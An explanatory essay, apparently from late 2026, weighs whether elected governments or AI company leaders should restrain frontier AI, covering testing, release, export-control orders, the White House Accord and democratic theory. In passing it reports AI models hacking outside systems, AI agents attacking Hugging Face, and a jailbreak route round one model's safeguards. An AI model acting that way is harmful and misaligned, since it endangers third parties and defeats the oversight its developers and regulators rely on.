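# Who should restrain AI: elected governments or company leaders

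## Who makes the decisions about AI today

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train artificial intelligence models that are among the most capable of the day. People in the field call these companies frontier developers. Their chief executives largely decide which models to train and when to release or withhold them. Some people want elected officials and binding law to take over those decisions. Others would leave restraint to the companies, and a third group would let the industry govern itself under a public regulator.

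Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Anderson Cooper on CBS's *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI, and gave this as a reason for regulation. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* that Cooper then asked, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?", referring to the head of OpenAI, and Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one."

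The interview almost certainly first aired on Sunday 16 November 2025. Rogelberg's article first appeared the next day, and Quartz placed the broadcast on "Sunday evening". The network's undated account, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, also fits that week because it mentions a Chinese-backed hacking campaign that Anthropic had reported a few days earlier. A clip circulated again in late November 2026, and Townhall, a conservative opinion site, mistook the interview for a new one.

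### Five decisions and who can overrule them

How much power the executives hold depends on the decision. The European column below is based on the AI Act, a 2024 EU law. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models who breach their duties under the Act.

| Decision | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to train a model | The company decides. Congress could forbid or license training and has not. | The company decides, but must notify the Commission when a model passes a set amount of training computation. |
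| How to test it | The company decides. Federal testers examine models by agreement; Congress could make testing compulsory. | The company has a legal duty to evaluate its most capable models. The Commission can run its own evaluation. |
| Whether and to whom to release it | The company decides. The Commerce Department can cut off access through export controls. | The company decides. The Commission can call for a restriction, withdrawal or recall, and fine a company that refuses. |
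| What to disclose after an incident | The company decides, apart from reports that state laws such as California's require. Congress could set a national duty. | The company must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and chooses what else to tell the public. |
| Where to build data centres | The company proposes a site. Local and state authorities grant or refuse permits, and courts can review them. | The company proposes a site. Municipal and national authorities grant or refuse permits, and courts can review them. |

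The American entries on testing and release need explanation because practice now differs from the formal rules. Few formal rules bind developers, and the country has no single comprehensive federal law on AI, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, access to their major new models before and after release. But those agreements left out other frontier developers and did not provide for telling the public about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

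The federal centre that does this testing has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to an Associated Press report carried by América TeVé, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems operate. The same article draws a comparison with car safety, where federal officials crash the vehicles themselves, share the data with the public and use it to set national standards.

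Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, governs the release of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), the scheme does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models.

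Companies may decline to take part in the White House's framework for testing AI models, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) already calls it "licensing". One reason to use that word appears in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. It reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has said the government would probably impose export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". Outsiders also cannot easily check how voluntary the framework is. The White House finished the detailed version in August but kept it from the public, according to CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner still listed which models it covers as an open question.

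Companies still largely decide for themselves what to disclose after an incident. When Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it had stopped a large cyberattack run mostly by AI, it chose the timing and content of the announcement. A year later, mandatory incident reporting was still only a proposal in Congress, though one of the leading ones, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

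Data centres are the exception among the five. A company needs land, electricity and usually water to build and run one, and local officials have a say over some of these, so residents can put pressure on the people they elect. But this influence is limited, because a company turned down by one council can look for another site and may still go ahead with the model.

### The tools, from weakest to strongest

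Voluntary restraint is a company's choice to delay, limit or forgo something profitable when no law requires it. Binding regulation consists of rules made under a statute and backed by penalties, court orders or the power to stop an activity. Several instruments fall between a company's private resolution and a court judgment, and they differ mainly in how easily the company can back out.

A safety framework is the easiest commitment for a developer to back out of, because the developer writes it and can rewrite it. The framework lists which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in 2023, tied tighter security to signs that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

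A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no court or regulator can enforce as such. Six companies made one in September 2026 by signing the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) summarises. They have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company that broke such a promise would damage its reputation and perhaps lose goodwill in Washington.

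An industry body's rules have more force if it can punish its members. A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-run body that sets and enforces rules. American stockbrokers have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which can fine a firm or bar a broker from the trade. A broadly similar standards body for AI is still being planned.

A company cannot opt out of a statute. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for makers of general-purpose models. Agencies can also issue orders under statutes, including some that legislators wrote with other technologies in mind.

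The clearest example so far of an agency order in AI came on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (The Hacker News, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known use of export-control powers of this kind.

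Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards, but it believed that the method was narrow and that other public models could produce the same results. This is the account of the company under the order, though the Cato Institute also found little or no justification for the controls. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a "statutory process" with clear rules and technical grounds. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

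Liability in court is as binding as any of these, and it can cost more than a fine. But it usually comes late, because someone must first be harmed, sue, and win or settle. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. By then, any models those books might have helped train had long since been built.

### Asking the public, representing it, and letting it decide

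In Townhall's fuller quotation, Cooper also told Amodei that "Nobody has voted on this". That complaint is about the lack of a vote on the technology, whereas "who elected you" is about the person in charge. Neither is the same as the finding that the public is worried.

Companies and officials do not have to act on what the public tells pollsters about AI. In a September 2026 poll by AP and the research centre NORC, for example, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI had been developing "too fast". Public hearings and comment periods on draft rules work in much the same way, except that officials must receive the comments.

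Citizens elect representatives to make decisions for them, and each voter picks one candidate who will vote on AI, taxes and many other issues. Democrats won control of the next Congress in November 2026 and intend to set limits on AI, but AP found no clear agreement on which ideas would be included in a final law. Voters who wanted such limits have therefore helped choose who will negotiate them, but have not yet had a say in what the limits will be.

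In a direct ballot, citizens vote on the measure itself. Neither the United States nor the European Union holds binding referendums across its whole territory, though many American states allow them. California's voters used one in 2020 to create a privacy agency, which now writes rules on automated decisions.

Townhall's commentary opposes putting AI advances to a popular vote. Fear would outweigh everything else, it argues, and a society that voted on each advance would stop advancing. Even if that is true, it does little to weaken the case for elected representatives, and the same commentary accepts that people need a way to remove those who govern them and that government should regulate the effects of AI. Wong, in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*, wants democratic participation in AI rules because lawmakers hear a wide variety of perspectives and remain accountable to their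 constituents, which doesn't require a referendum either. The remaining disagreement is over how much representatives should decide and how much they should leave to the companies.

### Who can remove whom

Accountability is the duty to answer for decisions to someone who can penalize or remove the decision-maker. Removal is easier to compare than penalties.

Voters can remove a legislator directly at the next election. Members of the US House of Representatives face election every two years, members of the European Parliament every five and US senators every six. Either chamber of Congress can also expel one of its members by a two-thirds vote.

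Regulators answer to voters indirectly. The president can dismiss the Commerce Secretary, whose department issued the June order, and Congress can impeach the Secretary. Voters who dislike what the department does can vote the president out, but a president in his second term cannot stand again, so they can only vote against his party. In the EU, Parliament can force the whole Commission to resign by a two-thirds vote, but it cannot dismiss individual officials in the AI Office.

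A chief executive answers to a board of directors, which shareholders normally elect. At Meta, however, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so no one can outvote him. Anthropic gave the right to choose most of its directors to a trust whose members hold no stake in the company. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The general public has no vote in any of these arrangements.

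Townhall replies that executives answer to government and to the market, which punishes bad risks. The market argument holds for customers, who can take their business elsewhere. It is much weaker for people who never bought the product but are harmed by a model anyway, for example through a cyberattack. Most arguments for restraint concern these people.

### What the dispute turns on

Most of the disagreement comes down to four questions, and there is evidence on each.

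Voluntary restraint by AI companies may not survive competition. Amodei said in February 2026 that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from the company that month, wrote of constant pressure to set aside what matters most. Rogelberg quotes both.

A majority of voters can think that AI is moving too fast and still choose their representatives for other reasons. When that happens, polls about AI have little influence on legislators.

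Wong favours democratic oversight but concedes that it is one reason policy is slow, and that policy-makers rarely have the relevant technical skills.

Some also doubt that citizens can trust governments with this power. The Cato Institute worries that an administration could use it against a company whose model it considers "too woke". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, feared regulatory capture, in which rules are bent towards the interests of the industry they govern. He accused those warning of AI's dangers of trying to regulate freely available models out of existence. Amodei himself told CBS News in September 2026, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could, and that he would prefer some form of joint oversight by several elected governments.

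## The case for control by elected government

People who want elected governments to control frontier AI need not claim that politicians understand it better than company leaders do. Their main argument is about who has the right to decide. It has four premises:

1. Decisions about frontier AI impose serious risks and changes on people who have not consented to them.
2. Anyone who holds that kind of power owes a justification to the people subject to it.
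3. Elections and law supply the justification, because voters can remove the people who decide, and because the rules are public and apply equally.
4. A chief executive's good intentions do not supply it.

If all four hold, elected governments should have the last word, even in cases where a company leader would have chosen well.

### Risks that people have not agreed to

*AGI and Democracy* (Lazar and Pascal, 2023), by a philosopher and a former adviser to President Joe Biden, calls it "self-evidently undemocratic" to let a few people at a few companies decide alone to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Lazar and Pascal define AGI as a computer system that can do any mental task at least as well as the median person. They think it could disrupt economies, politics and culture more than any earlier invention, but they deny that it is inevitable, since people are choosing to build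 it.

Much of the evidence that AI poses a serious risk comes from the industry. Some of AI's creators put the chance that it wipes out humanity within a decade at 10 per cent, according to Prospect's *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI* (2026). A company whose leaders believe anything close to that cannot also claim that outsiders should have no say in its decisions, even though nobody can check the estimate and a sceptic may find it absurd.

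A common reply is that nobody voted on electricity or the internet either. This is partly true, since no vote was held on either invention beforehand, and few people now think one should have been. But American states set up commissions to regulate power companies in the early twentieth century, and the federal government paid for the research network from which the internet grew.

The reply does expose a weakness in the first premise, because people often change one another's lives without asking. A new supermarket can ruin the grocer next door. John Stuart Mill pointed out in *On Liberty* (1859) that whoever wins a competitive examination gains from the losers' disappointment, and that the losers have no right to complain. The premise is therefore false if it covers every change that AI brings, but it is true of serious dangers to bystanders and of very large changes that nobody can undo.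 A chatbot that drives a rival out of business is like the supermarket, but a model that helps a stranger make a biological weapon endangers people who cannot protect themselves by refusing to buy it.

It is harder to say whether job losses qualify. An illustrator who loses work to an image generator is in much the same position as the grocer. But Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes the newsletter Obsolete, quotes Amodei's description of AI as "a general labor substitute for humans". If Amodei is right, people who lost one job to AI could not count on finding another, and that change might well be large and lasting enough.

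Examples from older technologies can also support the case for regulation. Karen Kornbluh, who ran the White House's National AI Office, writes in *Democracy should have the keys* (2026) that traditional communications companies had specific duties to the public, whereas digital companies have almost none. She blames a habit she calls "tech exceptionalism". To avoid the old rules, Uber said it did not employ drivers, and Airbnb said it was not a hotel.

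### When power needs a justification

Judges and tax collectors must be able to say why they may give orders to their equals. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) treats this as the central question in the study of legitimacy. It also finds that the main theories, which philosophers developed for states, are a poor guide to whether automated decision systems are legitimate. Applying those theories to companies needs care too, since a company cannot tax or imprison anyone.

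Many democratic theorists rely on the all-affected principle, which gives people a say in any decision that affects their interests. Erman and Furendal apply it to AI in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*. They conclude that the people AI affects should choose the goals of its governance together, and that consulting them only on how to carry out someone else's agenda is not enough.

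The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it cannot be right if taken literally. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her answer matters a great deal to all of them, but they do not get to vote on whom she marries. Some theorists therefore limit the vote to people whom the decision-making body can coerce. That rule would exempt AI companies almost entirely, since they cannot force anyone to use their products.

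Nozick's example suggests a better limit. The suitors have no vote because the woman is deciding about her own life, whereas a company that releases a model with strong hacking abilities is deciding how much danger other people's computers will face. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) calls this kind of wrong "domination", a term taken from the political theorist Iris Marion Young. People suffer domination when others set the conditions in which they act and give them no part in the decision.

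With this limit, the second premise does not cover most uses of AI. Spam filters and film recommendations, for example, do not need an election to justify them. This partly concedes an objection that Himmelreich (2022) makes in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, that calls for wider public participation in AI do not respond to a need for legitimacy.

Wielinga and Buijsman also explain why good results might not be enough to justify democracy. If democracy matters only for its results, anyone who could get better results has a claim to replace it. They look for a reason that does not depend on results, and cite a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods. Participants did not think the algorithm fairer after it was explained to them, but they did after discussing and trying out other divisions, even though 80 per cent of the groups kept the original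 one. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that participants may simply have learned that the original was hard to improve on. The experiment also measured only what people found fair, and they can be wrong about that.

### What elections and laws provide

Erman and Furendal describe two ways people can authorise someone to decide for them. Voters do it directly when they elect the European Parliament, and indirectly when their elected governments appoint the European Commission. Technology companies have neither kind of authority and represent only themselves when they help to write rules.

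Under the third premise, the rules are also public and equal. Most statutes meet that standard, but elected governments do not always govern by statute. The White House's unpublished testing framework and the June order to Anthropic both fall short of it. Winning an election does not make such decisions legitimate, even if officials never abuse them. The premise supports published law much more than private bargaining between officials and companies.

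Elections also confer authority only within a country's borders. A criminal using an American model can attack people in Kenya or Brazil, who cannot vote for Congress. Treaties could help, though Erman and Furendal note that citizens struggle to follow or influence international bodies. For people abroad, control by Congress may be no more legitimate than control by Anthropic, so the premise holds only for citizens of the country that makes the rules.

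### Whether customers have already voted

Townhall calls the free market "a different form of democracy". It argues that companies learn from customers which improvements people want, so the public is already steering AI. Townhall adds that what people do often contradicts what they say. In a Pew survey that Kornbluh cites, 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2026, up from 37 per cent in 2021, though many of those concerned presumably use chatbots.

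Sales are good evidence of which products people find useful, but they do not reflect the objections of people who are not customers. Customers' influence also depends on how much they spend, so a bank that spends a million dollars on AI has far more influence on a developer than a subscriber who pays $20 a month.

People can also sensibly buy something while wishing that nobody had it. A student may use a chatbot because her classmates do, but still prefer a rule that stopped the whole class from using it, which she cannot get through her own choices as a customer. The market objection therefore holds for prices and features but not for dangers to third parties.

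### Voters who know little about AI

Most voters could not explain how an AI model works, and research on elections gives broader reasons to doubt their judgement. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue that most people choose a party out of loyalty to a social group and then adopt the party's opinions, and that voters punish leaders for events outside anyone's control. For example, they believe that shark attacks off New Jersey in 1916 cost President Woodrow Wilson votes in beach towns. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall re-examined the evidence in 2018 and found little evidence that the attacks affected the vote, but the findings on party loyalty do not depend on this example.

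In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that citizens have a right to competent, good-faith decisions when the stakes are high, and that ordinary electorates violate that right. He is willing to consider giving better-informed citizens more votes. But his principle would not obviously justify putting chief executives in charge. They know a great deal about AI, but they also stand to gain enormous sums from decisions about it, which is a reason to doubt their impartiality.

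Another philosopher, Thomas Christiano, suggests in *The Rule of the Many* (1996) that citizens should choose a society's aims, while officials and experts work out how to achieve them. Biologists are better than voters at testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. But neither biologists nor AI engineers have special authority to decide how much risk of an epidemic people should accept in return for faster medical research.

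Aims and technical rules can't be separated neatly, because to choose sensibly between aims, people need some idea of what they would have to give up for each. If Achen and Bartels are right, many voters also take their aims from their party. Voters can still remove officials after things go badly, which requires less knowledge, though how far this changes policy is a separate question. Voter ignorance therefore defeats the idea that the public should vote on technical rules, but it is a weaker objection to a system in which elected representatives set the aims and specialists fill in the rules.

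The representatives may also be ignorant. Prospect describes a 2018 hearing at which Senator Orrin Hatch asked Mark Zuckerberg how he could sustain a business whose product was free, and Zuckerberg replied, "Senator, we run ads." But legislators can hire experts, and expertise inside a company does not guarantee restraint. Prospect notes that in 2008 almost everyone who understood the financial derivatives behind the crash worked at the firms that were out of control.

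Consulting more people would not necessarily help. Himmelreich objects that direct participation in AI governance duplicates existing institutions and uses a lot of resources. He also calls it "morally myopic", because it subjects some moral problems to public oversight and neglects others. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* likewise prefers indirect democratic oversight, partly because participation places a heavy burden on citizens. Organisers can also run consultations badly. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* criticises the organisers of one exercise for telling participants too little about its purpose and the limits of language models.

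*Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) calls eight common arguments against democratising AI misconceptions, while accepting that democratising it may have drawbacks. But even if Himmelreich is right, his position supports elected control more than it opposes it, because he rejects new forms of mass participation and would rather make existing public institutions more democratic.

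### Why good intentions are not enough

In a column reprinted by the Indian newspaper DT Next (2026), David French repeats a colleague's hypothetical in which the heads of Lockheed, Boeing, General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas controlled the whole American nuclear arsenal at the start of the Cold War. Few people would have felt safer on hearing that the four men meant well. The people who built the bombs had no authority to use them, and French wants the same rule for AI.

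French weakens the point by dwelling on the vices of particular executives. If bad character were the only problem, a better-behaved executive would solve it. The comparison is stronger if all the executives are admirable, because the public still could not remove them.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. Nuclear weapons have one main use, and the government ordered and owned them from the start, whereas AI models also write software and help with medical research. French claims that the heads of AI companies, unlike the bomb-makers, already have the authority to unleash their creations on the world. Yet in June a government order made Anthropic switch off two models. The comparison is good evidence that elected governments should hold such power, but it doesn't show that they will use it well. Elected control did not make the arsenal safe, since French himself remembers the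 superpowers coming close to open conflict about once a decade.

A company leader might instead claim authority from skill, but skill doesn't replace consent, just as even the best surgeon in the country needs the patient's consent. Publix, a German centre for journalism, describes a widespread belief that only the big technology companies have the know-how and speed to win an AI race against undemocratic rivals. Such skill is a good reason for governments to listen to companies.

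Some companies have sought something like consent by asking the public. Anthropic worked with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project to have about 1,000 Americans help revise the written principles for its model Claude. Lazar and Pascal welcome such efforts but distinguish giving input from having control. Whoever invites the suggestions also decides which subjects are open and what happens to the answers, and Lazar and Pascal expect investors' money to determine the agenda in the end. Amodei has suggested that representative governments could one day contribute to Claude's principles, but said in February 2026 that he would not seek this yet because legislation is so slow, according to Obsolete.

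Companies also speak of "democratising" AI when they mean selling it to more people. *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, by Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues, begins its criticism of this language with the Gilbert U-238 Atomic Energy Lab, a 1950s children's kit that contained uranium. Any parent could buy the kit, but buying it gave no one a say in nuclear policy.

Defenders of the companies also argue that voters have indirectly authorised them, because Congress may have left the decision to chief executives by not restricting AI training. But inaction is weak evidence of a choice, since Congress may have failed to agree. Governments that hand over authority usually do so openly. The Geneva Conventions, for example, give the International Committee of the Red Cross a mandate to monitor humanitarian law.

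This answer does narrow the fourth premise. If Congress passed a statute that left certain decisions to the companies, and kept the power to repeal it, company leaders would have the authority they now lack.

### Whether to build it at all

Lovely thinks the usual case for government control starts too late. In November 2026 Amodei denied wanting people to surrender their free will to AI systems, and said he had constantly argued for "legitimate democratic processes" to govern AI. Lovely replied that any such process would begin by deciding whether to build the technology, and that the public can offer only input if the companies have already made that decision.

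Lovely then asked Amodei whether the American public, or any other, would choose to build a technology designed to replace its labour. He also asked whether a citizens' assembly or a national referendum would allow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Amodei had not answered when Lovely published the questions.

Lazar and Pascal also want a "democratic greenlight" before any guardrails, and they add another reason. If a system were better than people at governing, people would be tempted to let it run public administration and eventually choose their priorities. Humans are bad at supervising machines that usually work, so their formal control might mean little. Citizens could still vote but would have little left to decide. Elections can correct mistakes only while people govern, which is a good reason to hold a vote before taking a step that might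 end human government.

Lovely's prediction that the public would vote against AGI is less convincing. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Kornbluh cites, 80 per cent of Democratic and 61 per cent of Republican voters supported stricter federal regulation of AI, but people who want regulation do not necessarily want a ban. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, complains that people who invoke democracy are usually smuggling in their own rules for society. Anyone who wants a vote on AGI has to accept that the public might approve it.

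There is also no single moment to hold the vote, because companies add capabilities step by step and no agreed line separates AGI from earlier systems. And one country's refusal does not bind another. But a legislature could vote on a definite step, such as whether to let AI systems build their successors without human direction. Lazar and Pascal cite human cloning as proof that societies can hold a technology back. Lovely's objection is consistent with the four premises and extends them from the release of AI models to the decision to develop some of them.

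### Which decisions the argument covers

Release is the clearest case for elected control among the five decisions that companies now largely make or propose. A government has a strong claim to decide whether a company may release a model that could give strangers the means for a serious attack. The claim is stronger if the company wants to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can recall them once they are out. A government has no similar claim over the model's price or conversational style.

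Training usually endangers nobody outside the company, so this argument for government control doesn't apply to most of it. The exceptions are training runs that could themselves cause harm and steps that might put a system beyond human control.

On Christiano's division, elected representatives should decide whether to require tests and how much danger is acceptable, while specialists design the tests. A duty to report serious incidents follows almost directly from the third premise, since voters cannot punish officials for mishandling an incident they never heard about.

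French says data centres are the only physical form of AI's potential control that citizens can reach, which may explain some of the anger at them. A council deciding on a permit can weigh noise, water and electricity, but it is badly placed to judge whether the model inside is safe. Residents who oppose a site because they think the model is unsafe are asking the council to settle a question that belongs to the national legislature.

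Developers also make too many smaller choices, such as which data to train on, for a legislature to vote on each. Lazar and Pascal expect the public interest to conflict with profit in many of these choices. They therefore want a "public option", a publicly funded developer alongside the private ones. They estimate that it would take about ten times the commitment behind the National AI Research Resource, an American programme that gives researchers access to computing power.

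## The case for leaving restraint to company leaders

People who would leave restraint to company leaders argue mostly that it would produce better results. They can accept that voters have a better claim to rule than executives do and still expect a careful company to prevent more harm than a slow or ill-informed legislature would.

### Who holds this view

President Trump comes closest to holding outright the view that restraint should be left to company leaders. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," he told reporters on 29 September 2026, according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

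Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia have both resisted new oversight, though neither rejects all of it. Meta refused in July 2025 to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, but Zuckerberg had publicly asked governments for new internet rules in 2019. Senator Elizabeth Warren, an opponent of Huang's, counts him among the executives who say Washington should not impose "meaningful regulations" on their business, AP reports. Huang told reporters in December 2025 that separate state rules would bring the industry to a halt and that a federal rule would be wiser.

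Dario Amodei and Sam Altman sometimes hold their own companies back, but they also ask for government oversight. In September 2026 Amodei called for regulation of every American frontier developer, including outside audits and evaluators working permanently inside the companies, and Altman said he agreed, according to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules the same month. Both men also argue that companies should keep particular decisions for now, and some of their arguments appear below.

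### Knowledge of the systems

A developer's staff watch a model throughout its training and can inspect records that outsiders never see. They also attack their own models to look for weaknesses. Federal testers have a small budget and usually see much less of a model's development.

The companies also do much of the research on making models safer. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told AP that developers need freedom to do this work as well as to improve what models can do. A rule that slowed all research could delay some safeguards.

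But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that self-testing can make a developer the main assessor of its own model. Expertise within a company also helps only if it reaches the person in charge and persuades them. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, OpenAI had the expertise, but its leaders overruled it. The argument from expertise is therefore a stronger case for giving engineers a say than for giving chief executives the final decision.

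Even the engineers may understand their models less as the models improve. Nat Purser, whose organisation wants compulsory audits for frontier developers, told AP that it is getting harder to work out why models act as they do. Developers would still know more than anyone else, but that might not be enough to make their judgement reliable.

### Speed

A chief executive can stop a release with one instruction. The day before Trump's remarks about self-policing, OpenAI halted the rollout of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Altman said on television that pacing the company's progress "includes sometimes not training a model". No federal statute required OpenAI to hold the model back, and Congress would have needed months at best to write one.

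Amodei relied on the argument from speed when he put off asking governments to help write Claude's principles. Obsolete quotes his wider conclusion that "we should be careful about the legislative process" when regulating AI. He has a good point about values, because Anthropic can revise those principles whenever a new model exposes a fault in them, while a law on how a chatbot should discuss suicide or religion might stay in force for years after everyone had noticed its mistakes.

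The point is much weaker for decisions about whether a dangerous model should be available. Even when legislation is slow, agencies can act quickly under existing statutes, as the Commerce Department did with its June order to Anthropic. The company's complaint that the order lacked detail does lend some support to the argument from expertise.

Lovely also sees a problem with Amodei's timetable. Amodei told CBS that joint oversight by several elected governments would be "the work of years", yet he has written that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2027. If both estimates are right, companies will make the most important decisions before the oversight exists. That is a reason to start work on the oversight early, and Amodei's call for regulation suggests he agrees.

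### Rules made too early

Legislators can also act too soon and require the wrong things. The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators had to add one during negotiations.

The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models may already be going out of date. Its strictest duties apply to models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, on the theory that more computation makes a model more capable. Since 2024, however, developers have made large gains by letting models compute for longer when they answer a question, and a threshold based on training misses most of that computation. Companies can update their own safety frameworks as soon as they notice such a problem.

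Bad rules can also entrench the companies that are already ahead. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion blog post, argues that large developers can afford compliance costs that smaller rivals and makers of freely available models cannot. But this concern is a reason to distrust rules that large developers helped write, and it applies equally to voluntary standards that Congress later copies into law.

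A legislature can reduce the risk by putting a general duty in the statute and letting an agency set the details. The Commission, for example, can already change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new Act. The flexibility argument is therefore a good objection to statutes full of technical detail, but a weak one to a basic duty to test dangerous models and report serious incidents.

### Reasons a company has to be careful

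Companies also have selfish reasons to avoid disasters. "Safety is how trust is earned," Huang said at the White House. A hospital will hesitate to connect a model to its records if the model has broken into other organisations' systems, so a developer that wants to sell to hospitals has to prevent such break-ins.

Lawsuits and investigations give companies another reason to be careful. On 29 September 2026 a legal nonprofit in California sued OpenAI over an attack by its AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The next day the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, disclosed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. But both depend on public law, so liability is an awkward argument for keeping government out. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, and the damage from a catastrophe could exceed that.

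Staff can press their leaders too, because skilled researchers are scarce and can easily find other jobs. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic to air his fears about AI. Nautilus reports that his post prompted many public warnings, after which Amodei published his essay on slowing development. The timing doesn't prove that the warnings led to the essay, but it is hard to believe that Amodei was indifferent to them.

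These incentives can make a company careful about harms it will pay for, but they don't settle how much danger other people should bear. Altman recently said that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin (2026) replies in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Altman was explaining how OpenAI's approach to strict guardrails differs from Anthropic's, so Amodei apparently makes the choice differently. If restraint is left to companies, the least cautious leading developer decides how much risk the public bears.

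### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026, is the fullest attempt so far to put this view into practice. Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang and Sundar Pichai of Google signed, as did Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

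The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the accord's text. The accord starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", then sets out four "layers of controls and audits" and an agreement to meet. On 3 December 2026 the White House and the companies set dates for some of these measures, which CNA lists.

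| Undertaking | What the text leaves open | Dates set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems | What counts as "robust" | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks the controls and sees that problems get fixed | How independent the team is from managers | 31 December 2026 |
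| An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls | Who chooses the auditor, and by what standards the auditor judges | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed | Whether the committee can stop a release | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |
| Regular meetings between the companies to set standards and best practices | How often they meet and who else may attend | None |

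A company that breaks the accord faces no stated penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but safety advocates object that this does not make it enforceable, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). A developer that falsely told customers it had hired an auditor might face a case for deceiving them. That case would rest on the false statement, not on the accord, which would give nobody a right to sue.

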